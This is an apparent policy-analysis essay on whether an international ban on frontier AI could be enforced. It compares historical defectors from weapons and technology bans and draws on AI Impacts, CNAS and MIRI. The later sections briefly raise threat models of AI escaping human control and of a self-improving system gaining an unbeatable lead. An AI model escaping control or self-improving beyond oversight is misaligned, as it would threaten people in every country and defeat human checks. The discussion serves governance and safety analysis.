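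Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no government would defect if it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. North Korea built nuclear weapons but hasn't used them, because it doesn't want to be destroyed. They concede that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might take the gamble. Their argument therefore depends on what leaders believe, and experts disagree about the odds.

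The pessimistic reading shows only that an unenforced ban would eventually fail. A delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

### The case that lone pursuers do badly

The record of those who went ahead is much more encouraging. The Soviet Union never stockpiled the genetically engineered weapons it wanted, South Africa got little from Project Coast, and He Jiankui went to prison.

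AI Impacts argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that such clusters are hard to build. If regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. States that flout international rules seldom attract the people and money they would need to build one. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs were less effective. AI Impacts judges that India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons comparable to American and Soviet ones of the 1940s and 1950s.

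A lone AI programme would have similar trouble. Its researchers could not publish openly or move freely between companies, and it would have fewer customers to pay for new chips. AI Impacts also expects training methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because talent and investment would go elsewhere. That would help other states stop a hidden project, which could not count on needing fewer chips every year.

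North Korea is the main difficulty. Its scientists were decades behind, but a bomb of 1950s quality was enough to deter an invasion. An AI programme might also only need to copy and modestly improve what others had built. AI Impacts accepts that copying a technology is much easier than inventing one, that researchers can work on AI remotely and that a finished model is easy to transmit. But it argues that governments can still prosecute researchers wherever they live and restrict the hardware.

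The argument also depends on the leading researchers living in countries that keep the ban. If the United States were the one state building frontier AI, it would already have the people, companies and chips that other lone pursuers lacked.

### The case that only weak states give way

A third reading is that the outcome depends mostly on which state the others are trying to stop. Iraq gave up its forbidden weapons after losing a war and letting inspectors in. Syria lost its reactor in one night and didn't retaliate. But the Soviet Union could ignore private protests, and Russia has never opened its military laboratories to outsiders. North Korea is poor, but its artillery helped to deter an attack.

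"Weak" here means unable to retaliate, so other countries might stop a small state with an imported data centre but could hardly force the United States or China to do anything. Finke thinks material penalties would have little effect on great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The illegal production of CFC-11 is a partial exception. China, a strong state, closed the factories without facing sanctions, but it gave up very little by doing so. Strong states can also restrain each other by agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the American security think tank CNAS, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful treaties despite their hostility. It finds that agreements are easier when only a few countries need to take part.

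This reading fits the cases since 1971 better than the other two readings do, though the cases are few and North Korea fits only if it counts as a strong state because of its artillery. It implies that an AI ban would depend on the United States and China each wanting the other to stop more than it wanted to continue. Together, they could then enforce the ban on nearly every other country.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

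How far these readings apply to AI depends on how useful the technology is to the state that has it, whether a lead could become permanent, whether the harm crosses borders, and how much time other states have to respond.

| Case | Value to the pursuer | Could its lead last? | Harm to other countries | Time from discovery to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Low, because it had to hide them | No | Possible epidemics | None: the Sverdlovsk leak came first |
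| North Korea's nuclear weapons | High | No | Yes, if used | Over 13 years to the first test |
| Human cloning | Low | No | Very little | No known birth |
| Gain-of-function research | Moderate | No | Yes, if a virus escapes | Possibly none |
| CFC-11 | Low | No | Yes | Years to decades |
| Gene-edited babies | Low | No | Very little | None: the twins had been born |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Disputed | Yes, if misused or out of control | Disputed: days to years |

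AI's usefulness is the strongest factor against a ban. CNAS considers military value the most important influence on whether states want to give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have mostly stopped using chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, which are more useful. AI could be valuable to armies and, unlike a bomb, it also earns money. NIPP argues that arms control suits weapons that inspectors can count, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. That is a good objection to banning all AI, but a weaker one to limiting the largest training runs, which need distinctive hardware.

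None of the earlier pursuers had a realistic chance of a permanent lead. Even the United States kept its nuclear monopoly for only four years. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI could break this pattern, since a system that improves itself might turn a short lead into an unbeatable one. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual, with much larger gains in some fields than in others. New drugs and weapons would still need testing and manufacture, which would give rivals time to catch up. No historical case can settle whether a single defector could gain an unbeatable lead or only an advantage that other states could tolerate.

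States have a reason to act when another state's technology could harm them. Few governments would risk a war over a cloned child in another country, but CFC-11 damaged everyone's ozone layer, and an escaped virus could kill people anywhere. AI that escaped human control would also threaten other countries. Such an escape might be easier to prevent than a laboratory accident, because a frontier model needs far more equipment than an experiment on a flu virus. But people who doubt that AI could escape control see much less reason for other states to intervene.

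The biggest difference may be how much time other governments have to respond. They had more than a decade between catching North Korea cheating and its first nuclear test. An AI project might give them far less. MIRI cites the possibility that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Scher and colleagues estimate the warning time could be a decade or more if governments dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, but they chose not to propose this, because it would also end most of AI's benefits.

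Even a year would be too short for trade sanctions to work as they have in the past. If governments prepared no response until they found a violation, sabotage and force might be their only options. Chip registers, export controls and hardware locks would have to be in place before anyone broke the ban.
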